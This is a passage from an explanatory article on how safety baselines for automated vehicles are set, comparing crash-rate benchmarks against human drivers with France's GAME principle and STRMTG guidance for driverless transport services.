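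The estimate of lives saved also depends on who switches to automated cars. The automated car in the worked example would prevent crashes if it replaced old cars but cause more if it replaced new ones. An early failure could also lead to more deaths by delaying better systems. Teoh and colleagues recall that a single crash shut down Uber's automated driving programme in 2018, and that another shut down the robotaxi company Cruise.

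A higher bar would still have allowed the Waymo fleet that GHSA was praising. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was below the average, the estimate for a model driver, and what the average would be if every car had automatic braking. The strongest case for a lower bar applies to a system that is only slightly safer than average but could spread quickly among people who now drive old cars.

These comparisons all measure risk per mile, but total risk also depends on how far the cars travel. Teoh and colleagues warn that added traffic from driverless taxis could reduce or reverse their benefit. At the crash rates they measured, Waymo's taxis would have more crashes in total than the human drivers they replaced only if they drove more than 3.2 miles for every human mile. For a car only 10% safer than average, 1.12 miles would be enough, and a taxi could easily exceed that by driving empty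 to its next passenger.

### How France chooses the baseline

France compares its automated transport services with similar existing systems rather than with the average human driver. Under the GAME principle, a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) applies this principle to driverless services on set routes or in set zones. The November 2025 version added goods transport to the passenger services already covered. The guide is not binding, but a company that follows it can presume it meets the legal requirement.

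The company works through the possible dangers one by one and can justify its precautions in three ways:

- It follows a regulation or recognised technical standard, if one exists. This takes priority over the other methods.
- It compares the new system with an existing one.
- It carries out a detailed risk analysis, either because no suitable reference exists or because it prefers to.

For the second method, the reference must be of the same type as the new system, so an automated road service must be compared with another automated road service, which can be an earlier version of itself. As with tramways, the reference needs at least two years of service with a good record, and its functions and operating conditions must be comparable. It should be in France or, failing that, in the European Union or a country with equivalent rules. An independent body approved by STRMTG assesses the choice.

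This comparison uses another automated service as its reference, so it does not get easier to pass when human drivers become more distracted. Companies also cannot count the crashes avoided when travellers switch from cars. STRMTG applies the same rule to tramways.

The third method can still involve a comparison with human-driven transport. If a new system has no suitable reference, the company may set a target from the accident statistics of different kinds of transport already in service. The target could be a maximum number of events per kilometre or per hour for each level of severity. The company must include a safety margin because the technology is new and the public is especially sensitive to accidents involving it, so the starting point is stricter than equality with human drivers.

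Many later targets can thus depend indirectly on the first system's target. Suppose a city approves a shuttle in 2026 against a target based on human-driven buses. Two years later it can approve a second shuttle by comparing it with the first, and later a third by comparing it with the second, without having to look at buses again. If buses have become twice as safe by 2036, the comparison between shuttles won't show it.

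As with tramways, the main protection is that a company must justify any gap between the reference and current good practice. It must also analyse each route separately, because no two routes pose the same dangers. But a company that modifies only part of a system has to bring only that part into line with current practice. A shuttle could get new sensors in 2028 and new software in 2030 while its brakes still met only the standards of 2026.

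Two years of good service may also be weak evidence that a small fleet is safe. Ten shuttles that each cover 30,000 kilometres a year would travel 600,000 kilometres in two years. If they caused a serious injury once in five million kilometres on average, they would have an 89% chance of causing none over that distance. A fleet five times as dangerous would still have a 55% chance, and could then become the baseline for the next fleet. Regulators could make the two-year rule more informative by also requiring a minimum distance, and could keep the original target as a limit that every later shuttle must also meet.
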